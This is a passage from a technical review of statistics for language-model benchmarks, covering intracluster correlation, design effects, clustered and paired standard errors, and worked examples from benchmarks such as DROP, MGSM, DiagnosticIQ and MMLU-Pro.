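Here s̄_c is the average score in cluster c. MSB also contains some within-cluster noise, because each cluster average comes from only m items. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* therefore estimates the between-cluster variance as (MSB − MSW)/m, with the average cluster size for m if sizes differ, and the within-cluster variance as MSW. These two estimates give

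ICC = (MSB − MSW)/[MSB + (m − 1)MSW].

For the four passages, MSB is 0.556 and MSW is 0.167, so the between-cluster variance is 0.130 and the ICC is 0.130/(0.130 + 0.167) = 0.44. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.44, or about 1.88, so the twelve questions provide as much information as 6.4 independent ones. If the software reports only the F statistic (MSB/MSW), an analyst can use the equivalent formula (F − 1)/(F − 1 + m), as *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)* does. The ICC estimate is negative when MSB is smaller than MSW, and analysts commonly report it as zero.

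If a publication gives both standard errors, a reader can work backwards:

- design effect = (SE_clustered/SE_naive)²
- effective sample size = n/design effect
- ICC = (design effect − 1)/(m − 1)

*Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* obtained its ICCs from design effects in this way. If the clustered standard error is twice the unclustered one, the design effect is 4 and the effective sample size is a quarter of the number of items. If it is three times as large, about the largest ratio Miller measured, the effective sample size is a ninth of the number of items. For the four passages, the ratio gives a design effect of 1.61, compared with 1.88 from the analysis of variance, mainly because the clustered formula underestimates the variance when there are few clusters.

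*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated benchmarks of 250 clusters and compared Miller's standard error with the naive one. The table adds the design effect and ICC that each ratio of the two standard errors implies for clusters of average size.

| Share of difficulty variance between clusters | Questions per cluster | Mean ratio of standard errors | Design effect | ICC of scores |
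|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8–16 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 8–16 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 8–24 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 0.23 |

The ICC of the scores is much lower than the share of variance between clusters because the simulation defines difficulty on the log-odds scale. Whether a model gets a question right also depends on chance, which lowers the correlation between scores. Using the between-cluster share, 0.5, as the ICC in the design-effect formula would give 6.5 instead of 2.6 with 12 questions per cluster. A logistic mixed model, a regression for right-or-wrong outcomes in which every cluster has its own intercept, can lead to the same error. Its usual ICC describes the log-odds, with π²/3 as the within-cluster variance, and is generally higher than the correlation between the scores themselves.

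Mixed models can also miss clustering that is present. In a first version of the simulation, a mixed model fitted to weakly clustered data estimated the variance components as exactly zero. The paper therefore computes Miller's formula directly.

Design effects are uncertain even with many clusters. In the simulation's middle setting, the ratio ranged from 1.46 to 1.73 over 30 repetitions, which corresponds to design effects from 2.1 to 3.0. For one model in Zhou and colleagues' data, with 99 problems, the ICC between runs was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.71.

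### The ICC of one item and the reliability of an average

Statistical packages often print two ICCs for the same data. *Intraclass correlation* describes the ICC in general as the variance of interest divided by the total variance, and the two versions differ in what they count as the total. The single-item ICC, often labelled ICC(1,1), is the ρ of the design-effect formula, and its total is the variance of one score. The average ICC, labelled ICC(1,k), measures the reliability of a cluster's average. Averaging m scores divides the within-cluster variance by m, so the average ICC is

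mρ/[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

which approaches 1 as clusters grow, however small ρ is (provided it is positive). In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, where listeners rated recordings of emotional speech, the single-rating ICC was 0.751 and the average ICC was 0.99.

Only the single-item ICC belongs in the design-effect formula. The formula already accounts for cluster size through m − 1, so using the average ICC would count cluster size twice. In the template example, with a single-item ICC of ρ = 0.3 and 20 variants per template, the average ICC is 6/6.7 = 0.90.

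| ICC in the formula | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item, 0.30 | 6.7 | 149 | 3.75 |
| Average of 20, 0.90 | 18.0 | 56 | 6.15 |

The mistake makes 1,000 items look barely more informative than 50 items, one per template. It matters most when clusters are large and ρ is low, because the two ICCs then differ most. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports both ICCs for ratings of simulated counselling sessions. For a panel of 15 human experts, the single-rating ICC was 0.20 and the average ICC was 0.79. With 15 ratings per session, the correct design effect would be 3.8, but the mistake would give 12.1. One of the language models, GPT-5.5, rated each session three times. Its ICCs were 0.85 and 0.94, so the mistake would raise the design effect only from 2.7 to 2.9.

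The average ICC instead measures how well session averages distinguish one session from another. A high value means they do this well, but it is not evidence of a large design effect.

### Repeated answers to one question

To analyse repeated answers, Miller writes the score on question i as x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's long-run average on that question and ε_i is the noise in a particular answer. With n independent questions and K answers to each, the variance of the benchmark score is

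[Var(x) + E(σ_i²)/K]/n,

where σ_i² is the variance of the noise on question i. This is Zhou and colleagues' formula for a population of problems in Miller's notation, and repetition reduces only its second term.

Miller illustrates the formula with a benchmark on which the model's chance x of answering a question correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12, and the average noise variance, the mean of x(1 − x), is 1/6. Asking each question K times multiplies the variance of a single-answer score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but the reduction can't exceed two thirds.

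An analyst who pools all K × n answers and treats them as independent will miss this limit. The table applies Miller's example to 1,000 questions.

| Answers per question | Total answers | Pooled standard error (points) | Correct standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

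As the number of answers per question grows, the pooled standard error falls towards zero, while the correct one can't fall below 0.91 points. The ICC between two answers to the same question is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. With ten answers per question, the design effect is therefore 1 + 9/3 = 4, and the pooled standard error is half what it should be. Didenko and colleagues identify this kind of pooling with Hurlbert's "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

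Repeated runs improved precision much less in Zhou and colleagues' data than in Miller's example, because runs on the same problem usually agreed, leaving little answer noise to remove. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest, compared with 42% in Miller's example. These limits depend on settings such as temperature, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.3. A model's word choices are less random at that temperature than at the 0.6 to 1.0 common in code evaluations. One answer per question is enough for a valid standard error over new questions, since the spread of the scores already includes answer noise, but separating that noise from differences between questions takes at least two answers per question.

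Setting the temperature to zero removes the answer noise, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance. Suppose the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is uniform between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so each x_i becomes 0 or 1 and Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is no lower than with one sampled answer per question. If the chances are instead uniform between 1/3 and 1, the expected score also rises from 67% to 75%, so the evaluation measures something different. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the researcher can use the probability the model assigns to the correct token as the score. This removes the answer noise without changing the model's behaviour.

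### Ten ratings worth fewer than two

Repeated ratings are also common when a language model acts as a grader. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measured how much information the extra ratings carry. Seven open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judged whether a candidate answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. The human-labelled items included 150 from a standard benchmark and 100 from a harder version. Each model rated every item ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments. One prompt withheld the reference answer.

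On the standard benchmark, the ICC between ratings of one item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 over the 21 combinations of model and prompt, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The researchers calculated these figures separately for items with correct and incorrect answers, so the high correlations aren't merely due to graders accepting correct answers more often. On the harder version, ratings were somewhat less correlated in some settings, but even unlimited ratings of an item would be worth at most 3.13 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size. The models' own ratings of each item's difficulty explained at most 35% of the excess variance.

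These numbers describe how much repeated ratings help to estimate a grader's average error rate across items. Repeated ratings help more if the aim is to learn how often the grader accepts one specific answer, because ten separate calls then give ten observations.

Ignoring the correlation also biased some estimates. The researchers fitted a latent class model, which infers the graders' error rates from patterns in their ratings without using the human labels. A version that assumed independent ratings underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from the human labels. Assuming independence makes a consistent grader look accurate, although a grader can make the same mistake ten times. Adding one parameter for the correlation raised the coverage of those intervals to about 90% on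 the standard benchmark, but only to 57% on the harder one. Most of the remaining failures on the harder benchmark occurred in settings where the grader accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The model can't identify those settings without labels.

### Software

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), computes the naive standard error unless the user requests a clustered one. As UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains, the user records each item's cluster in a metadata field and passes that field's name to the function, as in `stderr(cluster="passage")`. The guide's example clusters GPQA by subject category, which is a poor choice because GPQA's few subjects are better treated as strata.

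The reference manual, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, lists these options:

| Function | What it computes with a cluster field |
|---|---|
| `stderr` | Clustered standard error |
| `ci` | Interval from the clustered standard error and a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, or from a cluster bootstrap |
| `ci_wilson` | Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores, using an effective sample size |
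| `bootstrap_stderr` | No cluster option |

The Wilson interval suits proportions because it stays between 0% and 100%. Inspect computes the effective sample size by dividing p(1 − p), where p is the observed score, by the square of the clustered standard error. For the template benchmark this gives 0.21/0.0375², or about 149. If every score is 0 or every score is 1, the clustered variance is zero and Inspect uses the full number of items instead. A model that refuses all 1,000 prompts therefore gets the interval for 1,000 independent refusals, even though the prompts came from only 50 templates.

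Inspect calls repeated runs "epochs" and averages each item's scores across them before computing standard errors. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) cites this as the correct treatment. If a user turns the averaging off, Inspect passes every answer to the metrics separately, and the naive standard error pools them.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a small Python library that works on a table of item scores from any evaluation. Its `cluster_ci(scores, clusters)` function performs a cluster bootstrap and can handle both repeated answers and questions that share a passage. Its `ci` function offers Wilson and exact binomial intervals for right-or-wrong scores, which assume independent items. The documentation describes clusters mainly as repeated answers to one item. Miller's threefold inflation came from questions that shared passages, not from repeated sampling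 as Chandrahas says, so a user with one answer per question may still need `cluster_ci`.

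## How large the inflation is in real benchmarks

Researchers seldom publish both a naive and a clustered standard error, so evidence on how much clustering matters is scattered. Miller computed both in 2024 for Anthropic models on three benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP has 9,622 reading-comprehension questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the naive one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages.

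Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3 for DROP, 3.5 for MGSM and 1.2 for RACE-H, so the effective sample sizes are about 1,040, 700 and 2,850. RACE-H has little more than a third as many questions as DROP, but its effective sample size is nearly three times as large. A naive test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 52% of the time on DROP, 30% on MGSM and 8% on RACE-H. Miller concluded that the intervals published with the Llama 3 models were probably too narrow for reading-comprehension benchmarks.

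Cluster size and correlation contribute about equally to the gap between the design effects of DROP and RACE-H. DROP averages 16.4 questions per passage and RACE-H averages 3.3. Working backwards from the design effects gives an ICC of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.10 for RACE-H. Swapping the ICCs of DROP and RACE-H would give RACE-H a design effect of 2.3 and DROP one of 2.5. These ICCs are approximate. DROP's would be lower if some passages have far more questions than others, and RACE-H's could be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.12 because the published standard errors are rounded.

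### DiagnosticIQ and its 118 rules

*DiagnosticIQ* reports a much larger design effect. The benchmark tests whether models can recommend maintenance for equipment such as chillers and boilers. Engineers wrote 118 rules, each linking a set of sensor conditions to suitable repairs or inspections. A program then worked out every combination of conditions that would trigger a rule and wrote multiple-choice questions about each combination. For example, a rule that requires condition C together with either A or B produces questions about A with C and B with C. The program produced 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, about 45 per rule, and 1,510 that ask which action does not belong.

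On the 5,180 questions, the ICC ranged from 0.872 to 0.914 across models. These values give a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, the correction widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

The choice of unit affected the comparison of the leading models. The researchers computed Elo ratings, which summarize how often each model correctly answers questions that another gets wrong. They obtained intervals by resampling questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1727 (1711 to 1742), Gemini 3.1 Pro 1698 (1684 to 1714) and GPT-5.4 1692 (1678 to 1708). An appendix calls Opus's lead "statistically distinguishable" and describes its interval as separate from the other two, although it overlaps slightly with Gemini's. But a paired t-test that treated each rule as one observation found no significant difference between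 the top two models (t = 0.66, p = 0.507). The main text therefore concludes that the ratings rank the leading models but do not separate them statistically.

The paired t-test on all 5,180 questions, which ignored how they were grouped by rule, wasn't significant even before clustering (t = 1.43, p = 0.154), so clustering did not overturn a significant result in this case. Clustering probably does change the result for Opus and GPT-5.4, which answered 77.43% and 75.29% of the questions correctly. Without pairing, they differ by 2.6 naive standard errors (p = 0.01), but the rule-level tests found no significant difference between any of the leading models.

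### Why the design effect is nearer 10 than 40

An ICC of 0.9 is hard to reconcile with the other results in *DiagnosticIQ*. At 75% accuracy, the variance of one score is 0.1875. If 90% of that variance lay between rules, the standard deviation of accuracy across rules would be about 41 points. The maximum is 43 points, for a model that answers every question correctly on three quarters of the rules and none on the rest. The paper reports an average standard deviation of only 22.2 points, and models scored exactly 0% or 100% on just 7.3% of rules.

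The design effect can be recalculated from that standard deviation. With G rules of m questions each, the variance of the overall score is the variance of the rule accuracies divided by G, while the naive variance is σ²/(Gm). Dividing the first by the second gives

design effect = m × variance of the rule accuracies/σ².

The design effect is 45 × 0.222²/0.1875, or about 11.8, for a model with 75% accuracy. For one with 50% accuracy, σ² is 0.25 and the design effect is about 8.9. The effective sample size is therefore between about 440 and 580, and the 95% interval is 1.96 × 0.222/√118, or ±4.0 points.

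The paper also directly supports the smaller correction. Its intervals had an average half-width of 4.14 points with the rule as the unit of analysis, compared with 1.28 for question-level intervals. The ratio of 3.2 implies a design effect of about 10.5 and an effective sample size of about 500. The design-effect formula doesn't give a bound, although the paper describes its result of ±7.5 points as a looser one. With the right ICC, the formula should nearly agree with the rule-level calculation.

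The reported ICC appears to be the reliability of a rule's average, not the correlation between two questions about the same rule. Design effects of 8.9 to 11.8 correspond to a single-question ICC of 0.18 to 0.25. With 45 questions per rule, the ICC of a rule's average would be 0.91 to 0.94, close to the published values, and rules with fewer questions would lower it. The recalculation assumes that rules have similar numbers of questions. If a few rules supply a large share of the questions, the design effect for the plain percentage of correct answers is higher.

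Even after this check, the naive intervals are about three times too narrow, much as on DROP. The researchers explain the clustering by suggesting that models recognise the shape of a rule instead of evaluating its conditions, but the evidence for this is weaker. They simulated models for which every rule was equally hard, and real models scored at least 90% on more rules than the simulated ones did, by a median factor of 10.2. But a model that evaluated every condition would also show such an excess if some rules were harder than others.

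### Chatbot Arena, where clustering by prompt changes nothing

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared naive standard errors with ones clustered by prompt for Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. The median ratio of the two was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

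This is because visitors write their own prompts. Within a given pair of models, more than 99.9% of prompts had a single vote, and only one prompt in the whole dataset had two, so we can't tell from this result whether two votes on the same prompt would agree. Keeping only one vote per prompt changed each pair's winning margin by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Votes can still be correlated for other reasons. Someone who votes fifty times has the same tastes each time, and clustering by prompt doesn't account for this. The paper calculates that if all votes on a pair formed one cluster, a close contest that needs 1,051 independent votes would need 1,174 with an ICC of 0.0001. With an ICC of 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because the effective sample size could never exceed 1,000. This is an extreme case, since votes come from many people, but it means that a ratio of 1.000 for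 prompts is not evidence that votes are independent in general.

### Shared contexts and code repositories

Several analyses from 2026 found inflation between these extremes. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) evaluated research ideas that four models proposed in response to the same 200 sets of literature. It compared every pair of models within each set, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. The six comparisons in a set draw on the same literature and the same four proposals. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals for the models' estimated abilities by 11% for GPT-5.2 and 27% for GLM-5, with the other two models in between. The design effects are therefore about 1.2 to 1.6. The models' estimated abilities were far enough apart that their order stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

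SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks in which AI agents fix problems in 12 real code repositories. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) analysed the results of 134 agent configurations and estimated what share of the 8,911 possible pairs scored within five percentage points of each other. Resampling tasks gave a 95% interval 0.0208 wide for this share, and resampling repositories gave one 0.0238 wide, or 1.14 times as wide. Resampling configurations gave a width of 0.0435. For a claim about agents in general, the choice of agents was therefore a larger source of uncertainty than the grouping of tasks by repository.

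*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined how repositories affect leaderboards on five SWE-bench variants. Treating repositories as strata, which holds the mix of repositories fixed and resamples tasks within each one, gave almost the same results as ignoring repositories, and the number of models in the leading tier changed by at most one. Treating them as clusters, a sample of repositories whose tasks shift together, changed the leading tier in some variants. The leaderboard therefore depends on which treatment fits the intended claim.

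The ratio of the actual standard error to the naive one can also be estimated from the spread of cluster averages. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) tested two memory systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,985 questions about ten long conversations. Accuracy differed by 17 points between the best and worst conversations for one system and by 16 for the other. If the questions were independent and evenly divided among the conversations, the expected gap would be at most about 11 points. The larger gaps suggest that the standard error of each system's score is at least one and a half times the naive one. This estimate is rough because a range across ten conversations is very noisy.

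Two other studies with even fewer clusters also compared clustered and naive intervals. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) found intervals about 1.5 times as wide when it resampled five pairings of models instead of individual conversations. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) studied whether background information helps a model transcribe interviews. Resampling single recordings gave an interval of −1.1 to +1.0 points for the change in word error rate, while resampling the eight interviewees gave a narrower interval of −0.1 to +1.0. The researchers warn against treating the narrower interval as stronger evidence, because eight unequal clusters give an unstable interval.

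Clustering matters most for small effects. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models up to 2,700 fictional biographies and had them answer 116 survey questions as each person, which could yield more than 300,000 answers. The researchers first treated these answers as independent, then clustered the standard errors by both question and biography. After clustering, the large effect of a person's ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

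### Repeated answers

Repeated answers to the same prompt tend to produce large ratios, such as about two in Zhou and colleagues' programming data. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that treating ten ratings of an item as independent understates the standard error by a median factor of 2.8 on its standard benchmark.

The largest inflation is in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), a study of what coding agents cost to run. Each method had 712 runs, but these repeated a much smaller set of tasks. The ICC of cost between runs of the same task was 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the method, so the effective sample size was about 38 to 45. The naive standard error would have been about four times too small. The researchers avoided this error by averaging the differences within each task and resampling tasks.

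### Variation from wording and training

Two frequently cited studies of benchmark noise did not measure the effect of shared sources. In one, *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using the original and 20 rewordings of each question. They used a cluster bootstrap, with each question as a cluster and its rewordings as the observations. The error bars were narrower on the reworded questions than on the originals because averaging over 20 wordings removes much of the noise that a single wording adds to a question's score. This narrowing does not show how much a naive standard error understates the uncertainty.

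Their more important result, which concerns bias, is that accuracy with the original wording differed from average accuracy over the rewordings by up to 15 points, in either direction. On a task about causal judgments, smaller Qwen and Gemma models beat larger ones from the same families with the original wording, but lost to them on average over the rewordings. Wording effects that were independent across questions would be unlikely to produce a 15-point gap. Even if rewording a question changed its score as much as possible, the gap's standard error would be only about 4 points on the smallest task, which has 146 questions. The gap is easier to explain if one wording shifts many questions in the same direction, as a shared instruction would. Jo and Wilson argue that benchmark questions are dependent in this way because the same people or software write them all.

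In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values, and tested 21 checkpoints of each. The standard deviation of scores across the ten models was generally well below the half-width of a naive 95% interval. On HellaSwag, for example, the standard deviation was 0.21 points and the half-width was 0.93 points.

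The naive intervals may still have been too narrow. All ten models answered the same questions, so the spread in their scores does not include uncertainty from the choice of questions. The comparison also sets one standard deviation against a half-width of 1.96 standard errors. Using one standard error instead reverses the order on some benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the standard deviation across models was 0.57 points and the naive standard error was 0.37. If each question's result varied independently of the others between training runs, the standard deviation would exceed the naive standard error only by chance. The excess therefore suggests that changing the starting values shifts many answers together.

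The question format seems to contribute to the variation between runs. The ten models scored near chance on the usual version of MMLU, in which they choose a letter. When Madaan and colleagues had them judge the text of each answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points, below the naive standard error of 0.40. This may be because models that are guessing tend to favour particular letters. For a claim about a training method rather than one trained model, variation between runs adds to the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

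### The measured cases together

The table lists the cases that allow a comparison, except those with ten or fewer clusters. Figures marked † are calculated from published numbers using the formulas for the design effect and effective sample size, and the others are as reported. The row for 2,400 answers comes from *Who Gets Named*.

| Data | Observations | Clusters | Clustered/naive standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
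|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | At least 200 per model pair | Prompts, nearly all with one vote | 1.000 | 1.0† | Same as nominal† |
| RACE-H | 3,498 questions | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2† | 2,850† |
| Research ideas | 1,200 comparisons | 200 sets of literature | 1.11–1.27 | 1.2–1.6† | 750–960† |
| SWE-bench Verified, share of close pairs | 500 tasks | 12 repositories | 1.14† | 1.3† | 380† |
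| MGSM | 2,500 questions | 250 original questions | 1.88 | 3.5† | 700† |
| Programming problems, five runs each | 495 runs | 99 problems | 2.05 | 4.2† | 118† |
| Four models' repeated answers | 2,400 answers | 120 prompts | 2.4† | 5.9† | 407 |
| Ten ratings of one item | 10 ratings | 1 item | 2.8 | 7.8† | 1.3† |
| DROP | 9,622 questions | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3† | 1,040† |
| DiagnosticIQ, rule-level intervals | 5,180 questions | 118 rules | 3.2 | 10.5† | 500† |
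| DiagnosticIQ, published ICC | 5,180 questions | 118 rules | About 6 | About 40 | About 130 |
| Coding-agent costs | 712 runs | Tasks | 4.0–4.3† | 16–19† | 38–45 |

These cases show that naive standard errors on real benchmarks can be almost exactly right or three times too small, but they don't show what is typical. Researchers are more likely to compute clustered standard errors when they already suspect a problem, so the table probably overrepresents benchmarks with strong clustering. The table also has no benchmarks of separately written questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* gives some reason to expect less dependence in those benchmarks, since only about 1% of question pairs on ARC, a science benchmark, had clearly correlated results after adjustment for difficulty. That percentage can't be converted into a ratio of standard errors, however.

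The rows also describe different quantities, such as accuracy, cost and estimated ability. The design effect can vary even between comparisons on the same benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median design effect of 1.88 and a maximum of 31.5 for differences between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, with questions grouped by subject.

Measurements on one generation of models may not hold for the next. The naive standard error that Miller reports for MGSM corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%. For a model that answers nearly every question correctly, the ICC could be higher if most of its errors are on questions that are flawed in every language, or lower if they are occasional slips in single languages.

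Because the ICC cannot exceed 1, a researcher can calculate an upper limit on the inflation before running any model. With clusters of equal size m, the ratio of standard errors is at most √m. Average cluster sizes give limits of about 1.8 for RACE-H, 3.2 for MGSM and 4.0 for DROP. The correction will therefore be small when clusters are small, unless the grouping misses some other source of dependence. It can also be small when clusters are large. SWE-bench Verified has about 42 tasks per repository, which gives a limit of 6.5, but the measured ratio for its share of close pairs was 1.14.

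## Comparing two models on clustered items

Most of the measured design effects describe a single model's score, but people usually use a benchmark to find out which of two models is better. The design effect for the difference between two scores can be far smaller or far larger than for either score, so it must be calculated separately.

If two models answered separate samples of items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Miller points out that this unpaired formula wastes information when both models answered the same items. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference.

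### What pairing removes

The paired difference on item i is d_i = s_A,i − s_B,i, model A's score minus model B's. The mean of these differences equals the difference between the two overall scores. For n independent items, its variance is

[Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B)]/n.

The first two terms are the unpaired variance. The covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same items hard. Random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's, so it adds nothing to the covariance. In one of Miller's examples, two models' scores contain no such random variation, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula above, pairing then halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12 for a single item (Miller's figure of a third is an arithmetic slip). In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Anany Kotawala measured the gain from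 pairing in 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. An unpaired comparison needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one to reach the same statistical power.

Clustering changes the calculation again. Suppose the score of model M on item i in cluster c has five parts:

s_M,ic = μ_M + u_c + w_ic + v_M,c + e_M,ic

Here μ_M is the model's average, u_c is how easy the cluster is for both models, and w_ic is how easy the item is for both compared with the rest of its cluster. The term v_M,c is the model's own strength or weakness on that cluster, and e_M,ic is everything else. Subtracting model B's score from model A's gives

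d_ic = (μ_A − μ_B) + (v_A,c − v_B,c) + (e_A,ic − e_B,ic).

Both shared terms, u and w, have cancelled. The ICC of the paired difference is therefore

Var(v_A − v_B)/[Var(v_A − v_B) + Var(e_A − e_B)],

and this is the ICC that belongs in the design-effect formula for a comparison. It is low when clusters differ mainly in how hard they are for everyone, and high when the models are good at different clusters. Cancelling w can also push it above the ICC of the raw scores, because w adds variation within clusters to the scores but not to the difference.

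The survey statistician Kish saw the first of these effects in eight fertility surveys, where differences between subgroups, such as age groups, generally had design effects above 1 but below those of the subgroup averages. But when two models answer the same items, the difference between their average scores can have a larger design effect than either average.

Miller's formula for the paired clustered standard error is

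SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄)],

where d̄ is the mean difference and the sums include the pairs with i = j. The shortcut for a single score therefore works here too, with each item's paired difference in place of its score.

A reader who has only two published standard errors and a correlation can calculate the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation). If the standard errors are clustered, the correlation has to be between the models' cluster totals. The correlation between their scores on single items can be much lower, and using it would then make the result too large.

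### Two examples with opposite results

The benchmark has 50 templates with 20 variants each, and the templates are sampled from a large pool split evenly between two types. In the first example, the types are easy and hard. Model A solves 95% of the variants of easy templates and 45% of the variants of hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 40%. Within a template, the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Each model's scores are strongly clustered, but the difference between them isn't, because A leads by 5 points on every template.

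In the second example, A solves 75% of the variants of one type and 65% of the other, while B solves 65% and 75%. Their true averages are equal. The models get the same result on 90% of each template's variants, and on the other 10% only the model that is stronger on that template succeeds.

| | Same lead everywhere | Opposite strengths |
|---|---|---|
| ICC of scores (A, B) | 0.30, 0.27 | 0.01, 0.01 |
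| Design effect of scores (A, B) | 6.7, 6.2 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| ICC of the difference | 0 | 0.10 |
| Design effect of the difference | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Standard error of the difference, in points: | | |
| – unpaired, from two clustered standard errors | 5.30 | 2.27 |
| – paired, naive | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| – paired and clustered | 1.77 | 1.70 |

In the first example, combining the two clustered standard errors makes a real 5-point lead look like noise, because the lead is less than one combined standard error. The correct calculation puts the lead at 2.8 standard errors. Ignoring both pairing and clustering would give a standard error of 2.09 points, which is already too large, and multiplying its variance by the design effect of the scores makes it even larger.

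The second example is more dangerous because the problem isn't visible in the two separate scores. An analyst who finds design effects of 1.2 might decide that clustering doesn't matter and run a naive paired test. With that test, the analyst would wrongly conclude about 25% of the time that one of two equally good models is better.

Real models can differ this much in their strengths. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-2-70B scored 37.5% overall and InternMath-20B-Plus, a mathematics model, scored 37.1%, but InternMath was 29 points ahead in mathematics and 25 points behind in history.

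A regression can miss such clustering if it leaves out the relevant term. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* fitted a mixed model to the scores of six language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. With a random intercept for each subject only, the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. Adding an intercept for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the paired value of 1.28. But neither version lets a language model's advantage vary between subjects. The subject and question intercepts, u and w in the equation above, cancel in any comparison, so the regression assumes that the ICC of the difference is zero. The paper presents the regression as a generalization of Miller's paired clustered formula, but the two agree only when that assumption holds. Adding a random term for each combination of model and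 subject would remove the assumption.

### The top ten models on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala also compared adjacently ranked models among the ten highest-scoring on MMLU-Pro in version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Four of the nine pairs were "unresolved" when all 12,032 questions were treated as independent, and six were unresolved when the 14 subjects were treated as clusters.

"Unresolved" refers to statistical power. For each pair, Kotawala computed the number of questions at which a paired test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one:

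N* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D/gap]²,

where σ_D is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Clustering multiplies N* by the design effect. A pair is unresolved if N* is larger than the number of questions in the benchmark, which happens when the gap is smaller than 2.80 standard errors. Statistical significance requires only 1.96, so a pair can be both significant and unresolved. Kotawala stresses that an unresolved pair is not a pair of equal models, and that the label doesn't overturn a p-value.

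The last two columns of the table convert the published values of N* back into standard errors.

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation of scores | ICC of difference | Design effect | Gap in naive standard errors | Gap in clustered standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | −0.0003 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
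| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.012 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.0002 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
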